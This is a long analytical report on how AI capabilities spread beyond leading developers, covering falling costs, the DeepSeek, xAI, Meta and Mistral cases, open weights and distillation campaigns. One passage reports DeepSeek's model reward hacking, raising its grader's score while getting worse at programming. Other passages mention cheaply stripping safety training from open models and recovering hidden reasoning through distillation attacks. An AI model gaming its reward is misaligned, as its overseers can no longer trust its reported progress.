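How long a group must wait to afford a fixed capability depends only weakly on its budget. If only algorithms improve, at 6x a year, a group with $50,000 waits 4.2 years and a group with $5 million waits 1.7 years. This is the strongest argument for inevitability, because if the cost really falls this fast for everyone, even a very poor group is only a few years behind.

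These costs cover only the final training run. They exclude staff and the experiments leading up to it, as did DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million for its V3 model. A group would need considerably more than $5 million in total.

Meanwhile the leader's budget grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models rises 4.1x a year. If computing per dollar improves 1.4x a year, spending must rise about 2.9x a year. GPT-4's reported cost of up to $100 million in 2023 suggests a similar rate. That is about 22 times the low estimate for GPT-3 three years earlier, or eight times Ben Cottier's higher estimate of $12 million, so spending rose by 2x to 2.8x a year. Pilz and colleagues give an older figure, in which the largest developers double their spending only every two years.

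If the leader in the example increases its spending 2.9x a year, it is spending about $840 million after two years. A follower that stays at $5 million keeps reaching new capabilities but falls further behind. If costs fall 6x a year, the follower takes about 1.6 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one. If they fall 3x a year, it takes nearly two years. The follower can keep its lag constant only by raising its spending as fast as the leader does.

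### The cost of using a model

For someone who can download a model's weights or pay for access to it, the cost that matters is running the model. Developers charge by the token, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. MIRI's post quotes Epoch AI's estimates that the price fell 9x, 40x and 900x a year for three levels of performance.

These figures overstate how much the cost of completing a task has fallen, because newer models, especially reasoning models, often use many more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming, the cost fell by 5x to 10x a year. On the science test, it fell 31x a year for the highest scores but only 1.7x for the lowest.

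Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose by 3x to 18x a year because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 in its most expensive setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A follower with little money could therefore afford to use older capabilities, which had become cheap, but not much of the newest ones.

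*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. It uses the kind of price index that statistical agencies use for computers, which tries to hold quality constant across all the models on the market. The quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, though it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Nearly all of the decline came from better models arriving at similar prices, because sellers rarely cut the price of existing ones.

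Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted fall in the price per completed task. However, his task data are weak. They cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman used to estimate a fall of about 13x a year since 2023, and he applied token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to all earlier months. His result is a reason to distrust precise figures, but it does not show that costs have stopped falling.

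The slower and faster estimates can both be right, because Zhu's main index covers models of every quality, while the faster estimates mostly follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. A criminal or a small company that wants one capability will look for the cheapest model that has it, so the faster estimates are more relevant to how capabilities spread. But Zhu found that the cheapest models in his data fell in price more slowly than earlier studies had reported.

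For many harmful uses the price hardly matters. MIRI's post cites a study in which language models produced working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, for about $24 each. A criminal who can make money from an exploit would pay much more than that, so his main constraint is getting a model that is good enough. Often he could run it at home. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming card match frontier models from about a year earlier or less.

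### Whose methods get cheaper

Costs are falling fast enough to undermine any policy that relies on training costs alone to keep a capability in a few hands for ten years. But the estimates mostly track the most efficient or most capable developers at each date. In MIRI's data these include Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have experienced staff and plenty of chips. The calculation of how long another group must wait assumes that the group can use methods as good as theirs. People who stress tacit knowledge dispute that assumption, so the fall in costs cannot settle the disagreement.

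The historical record is somewhat misleading because the most important methods of 2012–2023 were public. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published a better balance between model size and training data in 2022. Anyone could read about these methods, though some could not make them work at scale. Now that the leading companies publish much less, followers may find it harder to benefit from the next decade's progress.

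In the worked example, a follower's wait depends heavily on its access to new methods. The follower has $5 million, algorithms improve 6x a year, and computing per dollar improves 1.4x a year. With the best current methods, it waits about 1.4 years for the $100 million capability. If its methods are always a year out of date, it waits about ten months longer. If it starts with the leader's methods but never learns a better one, it gains only from cheaper chips and waits almost nine years.

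## Who reached the frontier and who did not, 2023–2026

A follower needs good methods as well as money to benefit from falling costs, and comparing developers gives a rough test of how hard those methods are to acquire. A company that falls behind despite having plenty of chips probably lacks skill. If a company with few chips catches up without borrowing heavily from the leaders, the methods can't be very hard to acquire.

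### DeepSeek

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, published the weights of V3. By the company's own tests, V3 was about as good as the leading general models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Almost all of those hours went to pretraining, which used 2,048 chips for less than two months.

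According to the same passage, the figure covers only the official run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments" (trials that remove one component to see what it contributes). It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. Many readers still took it as the cost of building V3 from scratch. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day in January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that publishes on AI risk.

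DeepSeek also published its methods in detail. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because a router sends the token to a few of many specialised blocks, called experts. If the router picks some experts too often, the chips that hold the others sit idle. The usual remedy, penalising imbalance during training, can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects how often the router picks it, and after every training step it lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. DeepSeek had already tested V3's basic design on an earlier model, V2.

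DeepSeek pretrained V3 without ever going back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Three years earlier, Meta's engineers had to restart OPT-175B's training by hand at least 35 times, on half as many chips. Better software and hardware explain some of this difference, but DeepSeek's engineers were clearly very good at training large models.

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. If anything, this gap overstates the lag, because DeepSeek had previewed R1 publicly in November and had used a model from the R1 family to train V3. OpenAI had given its rivals little help. Talisman notes in *When the Commons Disappears* that OpenAI disclosed nothing about o1's design and forbade users to probe the model's reasoning.

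### How R1 learned to reason

The central method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program gives each one a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (A second reward, for following the required format, works the same way.) The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

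A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

It makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already occasionally solves hard problems. With this training alone, V3's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

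DeepSeek had published this algorithm in February 2024, so it was already working on the problem when OpenAI showed what was possible with o1-preview seven months later. The finished R1 roughly matched the December version of o1 on mathematics and programming contests but was much worse at recalling facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from China.

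| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces, programming (rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA, factual recall | 47.0% | 30.1% |

Training R1 cost $294,000 on top of the cost of training V3, assuming the same GPU rental price. That figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials of the approach on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

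### Could others follow the recipe?

DeepSeek's first paper on R1 left some gaps. In spring 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* pointed out that nobody outside the company knew what data one of the training stages had used. A later version, which *Nature* published in September 2025 after peer review, lists about 146,000 training questions by type and gives most of the settings. DeepSeek also wrote about two approaches it had tried and dropped, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts. One rewarded each step of the reasoning, and the other searched through possible continuations as a chess program searches through moves.

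The method still gave uneven results on other models. DeepSeek's own staff applied pure trial and error to an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters and got 47.0% on AIME, compared with 71.0% for V3 in the first version of the paper. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists similar attempts by other groups on models with 7 billion parameters, which scored 36.7%, 43.3% and 56.4%. The best score came from the phone maker Xiaomi, which had pretrained its own model. That model beat Alibaba's, which was more than four times as large, so the quality of the starting model mattered at least as much as its size.

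*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several groups' attempts to improve a very small model derived from R1. Only one produced robust gains across the tests, and another group's reported improvements of 10–15% disappeared. The paper concluded that reliable recipes were "still lacking". These were low-budget experiments run only months after R1 appeared, so they are weak evidence about well-funded followers, but they show that publishing a method did not immediately make it easy to use.

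### What DeepSeek proved

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the excitement in an essay at the end of January 2025. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, nine to twelve months before V3, and that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older. He expected the cost of a fixed capability to fall about fourfold a year. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an equally good model should cost about $7.5 million a year later, not far above DeepSeek's figure. On his account, V3 was roughly on trend, and the difference was that a Chinese company had got there first.

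He thought R1 was less impressive because reinforcement learning of this kind was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could build a good reasoning model at about the same time. He expected this to end once the leaders spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that stage. DeepSeek later disclosed that the stage cost $294,000 for R1, which supports his view that it was cheap.

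Amodei also cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, perhaps a third to a half of what xAI had in its largest cluster. DeepSeek has not confirmed that number. Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, because Anthropic competes with it and he was arguing that export controls mattered more than ever. But DeepSeek's own V3 report supports his main point that $5.576 million was not the full cost.

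DeepSeek is good evidence against a strong know-how barrier. Its staff reproduced a secret new kind of model within months and with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a "speculative guesstimate" of ten times as many for o1. But DeepSeek already had experienced engineers, years of published work behind it and thousands of chips. It also had some indirect help. It acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't seek them out.

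### xAI, Meta and Mistral

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a founding team drawn largely from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading laboratories. The company says it built its first large cluster, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in 122 days, and it soon doubled the cluster's size. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, 19 months after the announcement. At launch, Grok 3 led a popular ranking of models in which people vote between anonymous answers.

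A new firm could reach the frontier in under two years if it hired people who had done the work before and bought an enormous number of chips. xAI seems to have used compute partly as a substitute for skill. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. Consistent with this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet soon matched Grok 3 on one measure with far less compute. Most of xAI's founding researchers had left by the spring of 2026, after SpaceX bought the company.

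Meta is the clearest case of a rich developer that fell behind. Llama 3 was close to the frontier in the summer of 2024. That October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, a bigger cluster than any he had seen reported. But the two Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025 disappointed developers. A version tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released, came second in the same public ranking that Grok 3 had led. The released version ranked around thirtieth. Meta postponed a much larger model, Behemoth.

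People offered several explanations for Meta's difficulties. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training work at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, said in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* that people described a "Game-of-Thrones" environment in which executives competed for credit for improving test scores. SemiAnalysis blamed technical decisions, including one to change, partway through Behemoth's training run, how the model assigned tokens to experts. It also reported that Meta's researchers struggled to turn promising small experiments into successful large runs. Meta had also lost experienced staff. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that only three of the 14 people who wrote the original LLaMA paper still worked there.

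Meta responded by buying expertise. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work and reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth $100 million or more. His team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and independent testers placed it just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta conceded that the model was weaker at coding and long tasks.

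Meta also claimed that its new methods needed less than a tenth of the compute to reach Llama 4's level. Epoch AI's best guess is that the whole industry improved by about that much each year, so the claim is consistent with Meta having only kept up with the average. Still, Meta recovered within about ten months of starting its hiring campaign, so whatever it had been missing was not very hard to replace for a firm that could pay almost any salary.

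More compute would probably have helped Mistral more than further know-how. Its three founders had as much relevant experience as almost anyone. Two had worked on LLaMA at Meta, and the third came from DeepMind. They started the French company in the spring of 2023 and that autumn released a small model that beat much larger open ones. Mistral trained its Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The model compared well with other open models of its type but did not match the best closed ones. In late 2026 Mistral was still supplying useful, relatively cheap models, and the leading open models came from China.

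| Developer and model | Compute reported | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1 | 2,048 H800s for V3's final run | About 4 months after o1-preview | Close to o1 on mathematics and coding |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Cluster of 100,000 H100s, later doubled | 19 months after the company's launch | At or near the frontier |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Cluster of more than 100,000 H100s | A year after Llama 3 | Well behind the frontier |
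| Meta, Muse Spark | Not disclosed | About 10 months after the hiring campaign began | Just behind the frontier |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 3,000 H200s | About 2½ years after founding | Good among open models, behind closed ones |

The compute column is only a rough guide, since a cluster's size doesn't reveal how much of it went into one model.

### What the unwritten skill consists of

A large training run is too expensive to repeat many times, so researchers test ideas on small models and guess which will work at full size. Some guesses are wrong because a method's value can change with scale. This happened with the Transformer in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and a cautious researcher might have rejected a method like that after a small test. DeepSeek's trial with 30 billion parameters correctly predicted the result of its large run, but according to SemiAnalysis, some of Meta's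 trials failed to predict theirs.

Lambert adds that results don't always carry over from one laboratory to another. A model's design depends on how the developer's chips are connected, what data the developer has and how it plans to serve users. Chinese researchers told him they test DeepSeek's published innovations and find that some don't improve their own models. Every developer must therefore repeat some experiments even when its competitors publish everything.

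Developers also need to be able to diagnose problems in training. While training R1, DeepSeek saw the reward from one stage keep rising as the model got worse at programming contests. The model had learned to get high scores from the program that graded its answers without giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking. A team that watched only the reward would have thought the run was going well. DeepSeek limited this stage to the last 400 steps.

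Default settings can also mislead newcomers. When DeepSeek compared its algorithm with an older one called PPO, PPO did much worse with one setting at 0.95, the default in most open-source software, but nearly as well as DeepSeek's algorithm with it at 1.0. A newcomer who used the default could easily have concluded that PPO itself was no good. Someone had to discover this detail, but DeepSeek has now published it, so it no longer needs to pass from person to person.

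Developers also need skill to build post-training environments, which are sets of tasks that a program can score automatically. For R1, DeepSeek gathered more than 7,600 programming problems from two contest websites that don't publish their full tests. It had a model write new tests and kept only those that accepted correct solutions and caught wrong ones. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not check them reliably. It did little of this training on real software engineering because each attempt took too long to score, and R1 improved less there.

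Environments for agents are harder to build, and it is hardest there to separate the effects of money from those of skill. Lambert expects the American leaders to pull ahead in law, medicine and finance because they can pay professionals hundreds of dollars an hour to create tasks and Chinese laboratories can't.

### Keeping up with less compute

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer might make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute. The developer could invent better methods faster than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or distil the leader's models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leader.

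Scarcity can encourage invention, as DeepSeek's work illustrates, and a leader may hesitate to risk a very large training run on an untested idea. But experiments also need compute, and OpenAI and Google produced most of the major advances, including reasoning models. Leaders can also copy poorer developers by reading the papers they publish. A follower that learned a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. Epoch AI expects distillation to be the biggest help to followers, but not to close the gap.

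Accounts from inside Chinese laboratories mostly fit this analysis. Lambert, who visited many of them in 2026, described them as "fast-following", meaning that they know what a good product looks like and set out to make a cheaper one. He thinks their many young researchers help because they do unglamorous work without fighting over credit. However, he was shocked by how long one laboratory said its pretraining run had taken. American companies avoid runs of more than a few months because a failure would waste too much time, but a developer with too few chips has no choice. Lambert wondered whether the laboratory would have survived a failed run.

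Some delays come from exclusive contracts for training data. According to AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, people in the industry say that an American laboratory might pay about $10 million for a set of expert training data with one or two months of exclusive use, and that Chinese laboratories buy part of the set for $1–2 million once the exclusivity ends. The newsletter also reports hearing that other Chinese developers build on DeepSeek's open models and sometimes simply wait for the next one.

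These are unverified anecdotes, and the second is at least exaggerated. Lambert saw laboratories spending heavily on pretraining their own models, which they would not do if DeepSeek's were good enough. But if the story about data is true, part of the apparent gap in research ability is only a delay in purchasing. AI Proem argues that these developers' "taste" lies in choosing which data and tasks to train on and which tests to aim for.

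### How much of the lag is know-how?

The only calculation available is a rough one for China. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that Chinese developers are about six and a half months behind the American frontier, when their compute would suggest a lag of about 13 months. A follower's lag is roughly the delay from missing compute, plus the delay from missing know-how, minus the time saved by borrowing from the leaders. On these figures, borrowing must save Chinese developers about six and a half months, plus any delay from missing know-how.

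80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap. That would account for all of the six and a half months and leave almost nothing for missing know-how to explain. But all these numbers are uncertain. If borrowing saves nine months instead, missing know-how adds two and a half months. Chinese developers may also be more skilled than their rivals at using scarce chips, and then the know-how term would be negative.

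For an experienced and reasonably funded developer, missing know-how probably adds at most a few months to the lag. Meta's failure suggests that it can delay a badly organised company by about a year, even with abundant chips. xAI's 19 months also covered founding the company and building a data centre, so they are an upper limit on how long a rich newcomer with experienced staff needed to acquire the know-how.

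Every developer discussed here had experienced people from the start or hired them, so these cases do not show how long the delay would be for a group that cannot hire them. It could be much longer. Groups that tried without experienced people and failed have mostly left no record.

More cases of this kind also can't fully separate the effects of know-how and compute, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments, which teach its staff and attract better researchers. A clean test would need two teams with equal compute and no access to the leader's models, only one of which had experienced staff. Nobody has run one, and the companies that come closest to it don't publish how much compute they use.

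## What open weights and distillation pass on

A follower can use a leader's results without learning everything the leader had to learn to achieve them. It can download a model whose developer has published the weights, or distil a stronger model by training its own on that model's outputs. These routes therefore matter most to groups that cannot hire experienced staff.

### What a download contains

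The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights eleven days later, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). In blind tests by developers, it beat every rival at front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3.

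Anyone who downloads K3 can run and adapt it on their own machines, where Moonshot cannot see their prompts or cut off their access. They can also undo its safety training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American use of Chinese models with the House select committee on China, estimated that undoing the safety training of a recent Zhipu model costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

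As with Llama 3, the download leaves out the training data, the full training code and any record of failed experiments. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish code and data, and notes that most models called open are only open-weight. Chinese developers also often publish papers about their methods, and for a group that wants to learn how to train models, those papers are more useful than the weights.

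K3's size limits who can use the download directly. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, and holding them in memory requires about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing such large models changes little, because most people lack the compute to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security. Zhipu publishes large models itself, so the engineer has an interest in this view. People can also rent the chips by the hour, and someone who wants a single working exploit does not need much scale.

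Developers cannot recall published weights. Cheung and Wang point out that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went. By early 2026, people had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that companies can rename an adapted model and use it in other products without disclosing its origin.

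Downloading open weights can save a company the cost of pretraining a strong model. Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in August 2026, built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had already paid to pretrain, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. In November 2026 Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor has an alternative because SpaceX also develops Grok, but companies without such an owner would find the change harder. Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, notes that Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have published models too, but judges them worse than the Chinese ones.

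### Why Chinese companies publish

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to give their models away. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. They saw that a company could become famous by releasing an open model and still earn money by selling access. He also thought Zhipu had no other way into the American market, because customers there would not trust a Chinese company's own service.

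Open weights also help China cope with its shortage of chips. Cheung and Wang argue that developers around the world improve the published models, which partly makes up for the computing power Chinese companies lack. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to a model once they have its weights, which makes customers less dependent on Nvidia's software.

The Chinese government encourages open release. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, judge that its support has played a substantial role but is not the only cause, and is not guaranteed to continue. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Some officials may see it that way, but Chinese companies take different approaches. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without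 releasing its weights. According to Chinese press reports, Alibaba's technical staff wanted to release everything, while its managers cared more about revenue.

The supply of free models depends on someone continuing to pay to train them. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. China's Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. If Chinese developers stopped releasing model weights, Cursor could keep using Kimi K2.5 for years, but it would need another source for its next base model.

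### How much Americans use them

The usual figures on model use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to hundreds of models. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter traffic which found that Chinese open models' share of worldwide use rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. By July 2026, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). That month, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter.

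OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. It probably overstates the Chinese share of paid use, because its customers shop around and it misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But as Uren points out, it also misses companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

Two such companies gave details to the House committees. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Neither company has paid the developers. Luong repeats an investor's rough guess, which is not based on a survey,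 that 80% of American startups build on Chinese models.

Price explains much of this. According to the House committees, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when companies buy access to both. Airbnb also told the committees that closed models were less flexible. For jobs like these, a model somewhat behind the frontier is good enough.

### How distillation works

Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015, for programs that recognise images and speech. They called the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. For a language model, the training program would reduce this quantity at each token:

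L = −Σ pᵢ · ln qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 6% and everything else 4%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Treating "everything else" as a single token, L is 0.77. It falls to its minimum, 0.39, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student therefore learns from one example that Canberra is right and how much probability to give the wrong answer, Sydney.

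Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal all these probabilities. A customer sees only the token the model outputs, so p is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for everything else. From this, Nathan Lambert concludes in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, that the technical form of distillation is impossible through an API, the interface through which developers buy access.

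Distillation, as people now use the term, is mostly a way to make training data. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) describes it as prompting one model to generate outputs and training another on them. The stronger model can write worked answers, clean up existing data, invent exercises or grade the weaker model's attempts. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for instance, distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones.

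Toner stresses that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip only some phases of training, so nobody can steal a whole model this way. A thief who copied the weights would get all of the model's capabilities without needing the team, the months of research or the money to build it. Toner thinks the weights of leading models probably take up several terabytes, which makes them difficult but possible to steal.

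She treats training methods as a separate kind of secret. Some fit in a single sentence, and Harry Collins would call many of them relational knowledge. Neither weights nor distilled answers contain them. Hackers sometimes get the missing information directly. One gained access to OpenAI's internal discussions in 2023, and in 2026 others took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories.

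### The allegations against Chinese companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
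| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the three companies had bought access through resellers who ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. It attributed the campaigns to the companies using account records and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. OpenAI and Google also published accounts of distillation by Chinese companies that winter, and Toner thinks there is strong evidence that it happens.

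Anthropic caught MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is right, MiniMax was relying on the leader for a steady supply of new training data.

Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that critics accused Moonshot of distilling Western models immediately after it released Kimi K3, which Moonshot claimed was on a par with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In October, Anthropic accused Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, of distilling American models' hacking abilities while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment.

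Some Chinese scholars reply that distilling American models is not really theft. One, at Xiangtan University, argues that the American companies' terms against distillation are practically unenforceable, because copyright protects expression, not the capabilities that distillation copies. Lambert adds that American academics and small developers have also long broken sellers' terms by training on the outputs of models they don't own, and that no company has acted against the small developers.

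### How much it contributes

Anthropic says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on what these companies extracted. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly concluded that much of the apparent progress rests on distillation. Both want tighter controls on China, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps, but that public information does not show how much. She doubts it is the main reason Chinese companies follow so quickly. Cheung, who is very worried about distillation's military uses, also calls its role "not decisive".

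Lambert tried to quantify Anthropic's allegations. He thought 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. For the other two companies, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and got a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is far less than the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, but it is large for post-training. Lambert's own team used 20 billion tokens to teach its open model Olmo 3 to follow instructions. He concluded that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he would not call it a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training.

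His estimate covers only the traffic that Anthropic detected, and he admits that nobody knows how much went unnoticed or came from other American models. This may partly explain why his view differs from the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation closes half of China's gap.

Training on a stronger model's answers also takes skill. Lambert says researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that small models trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly picked up its style but not its abilities. A company with good researchers can test different mixtures of data and keep what works, so distillation helps skilled followers more than unskilled ones.

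Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that DeepSeek used for R1, is even harder to copy from a stronger model. A model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them uses most of the computing in this stage. The stronger model can supply exercises or grade the attempts, but it cannot generate them. As this stage becomes more important, followers need more chips of their own, no matter how good their access to a leader's answers is.

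A student model can outperform its teacher. Lambert gives the example of a Claude Sonnet model that for a time outperformed the larger Opus, partly, he believes, because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. But Anthropic had unrestricted access to both models and knew how it had trained them, so it was in a much stronger position than a Chinese company with a reseller's account.

### When access narrowed

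A reasoning model's written reasoning is especially valuable to a distiller because, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains, it can contain information that the final answer omits. A student model that sees only the correct answer to a hard problem has to work out the steps itself. OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning since o1, and Google later stopped showing Gemini's, but distillers found ways to recover some of it.

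In autumn 2026 the companies made that much harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported on 12 October that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%, though it called this early evidence. According to its help page, Anthropic no longer lets any API customer using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, two of its newest models, alter the earlier parts of a conversation around the hidden reasoning. OpenAI's automated attacks on its own models recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones.

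These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic cannot count distillers it hasn't detected. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. That figure describes hidden reasoning, so distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers, which are also useful for training.

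Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic by imposing the restrictions. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests that its filters block, and a few of those come from legitimate users. Some developers had to rewrite their software. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold. Lambert predicted in February that fully preventing distillation would be almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models, and he did not expect any leading company to stop selling that access.

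Any effect on Chinese models would take months to appear, because their developers can keep training on the data they have already collected. Smaller groups can also distill from Kimi K3. Anyone who can run it can see all of its output probabilities and train another model to match them, which is the original form of distillation, and no company can cut off their access. DeepSeek did something similar when it used R1 to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. Moonshot has fewer options because it needs a teacher better than K3, and the few companies that have one sell access on their own terms.

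## How far behind the followers are

Followers trail the leaders even with help from open weights and distillation, and several researchers have measured the gap. Most compare open-weight models with closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

### Timing a follower

Researchers can measure the lag by setting score thresholds on a benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they count the days from when the first closed model passes it to when the first open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

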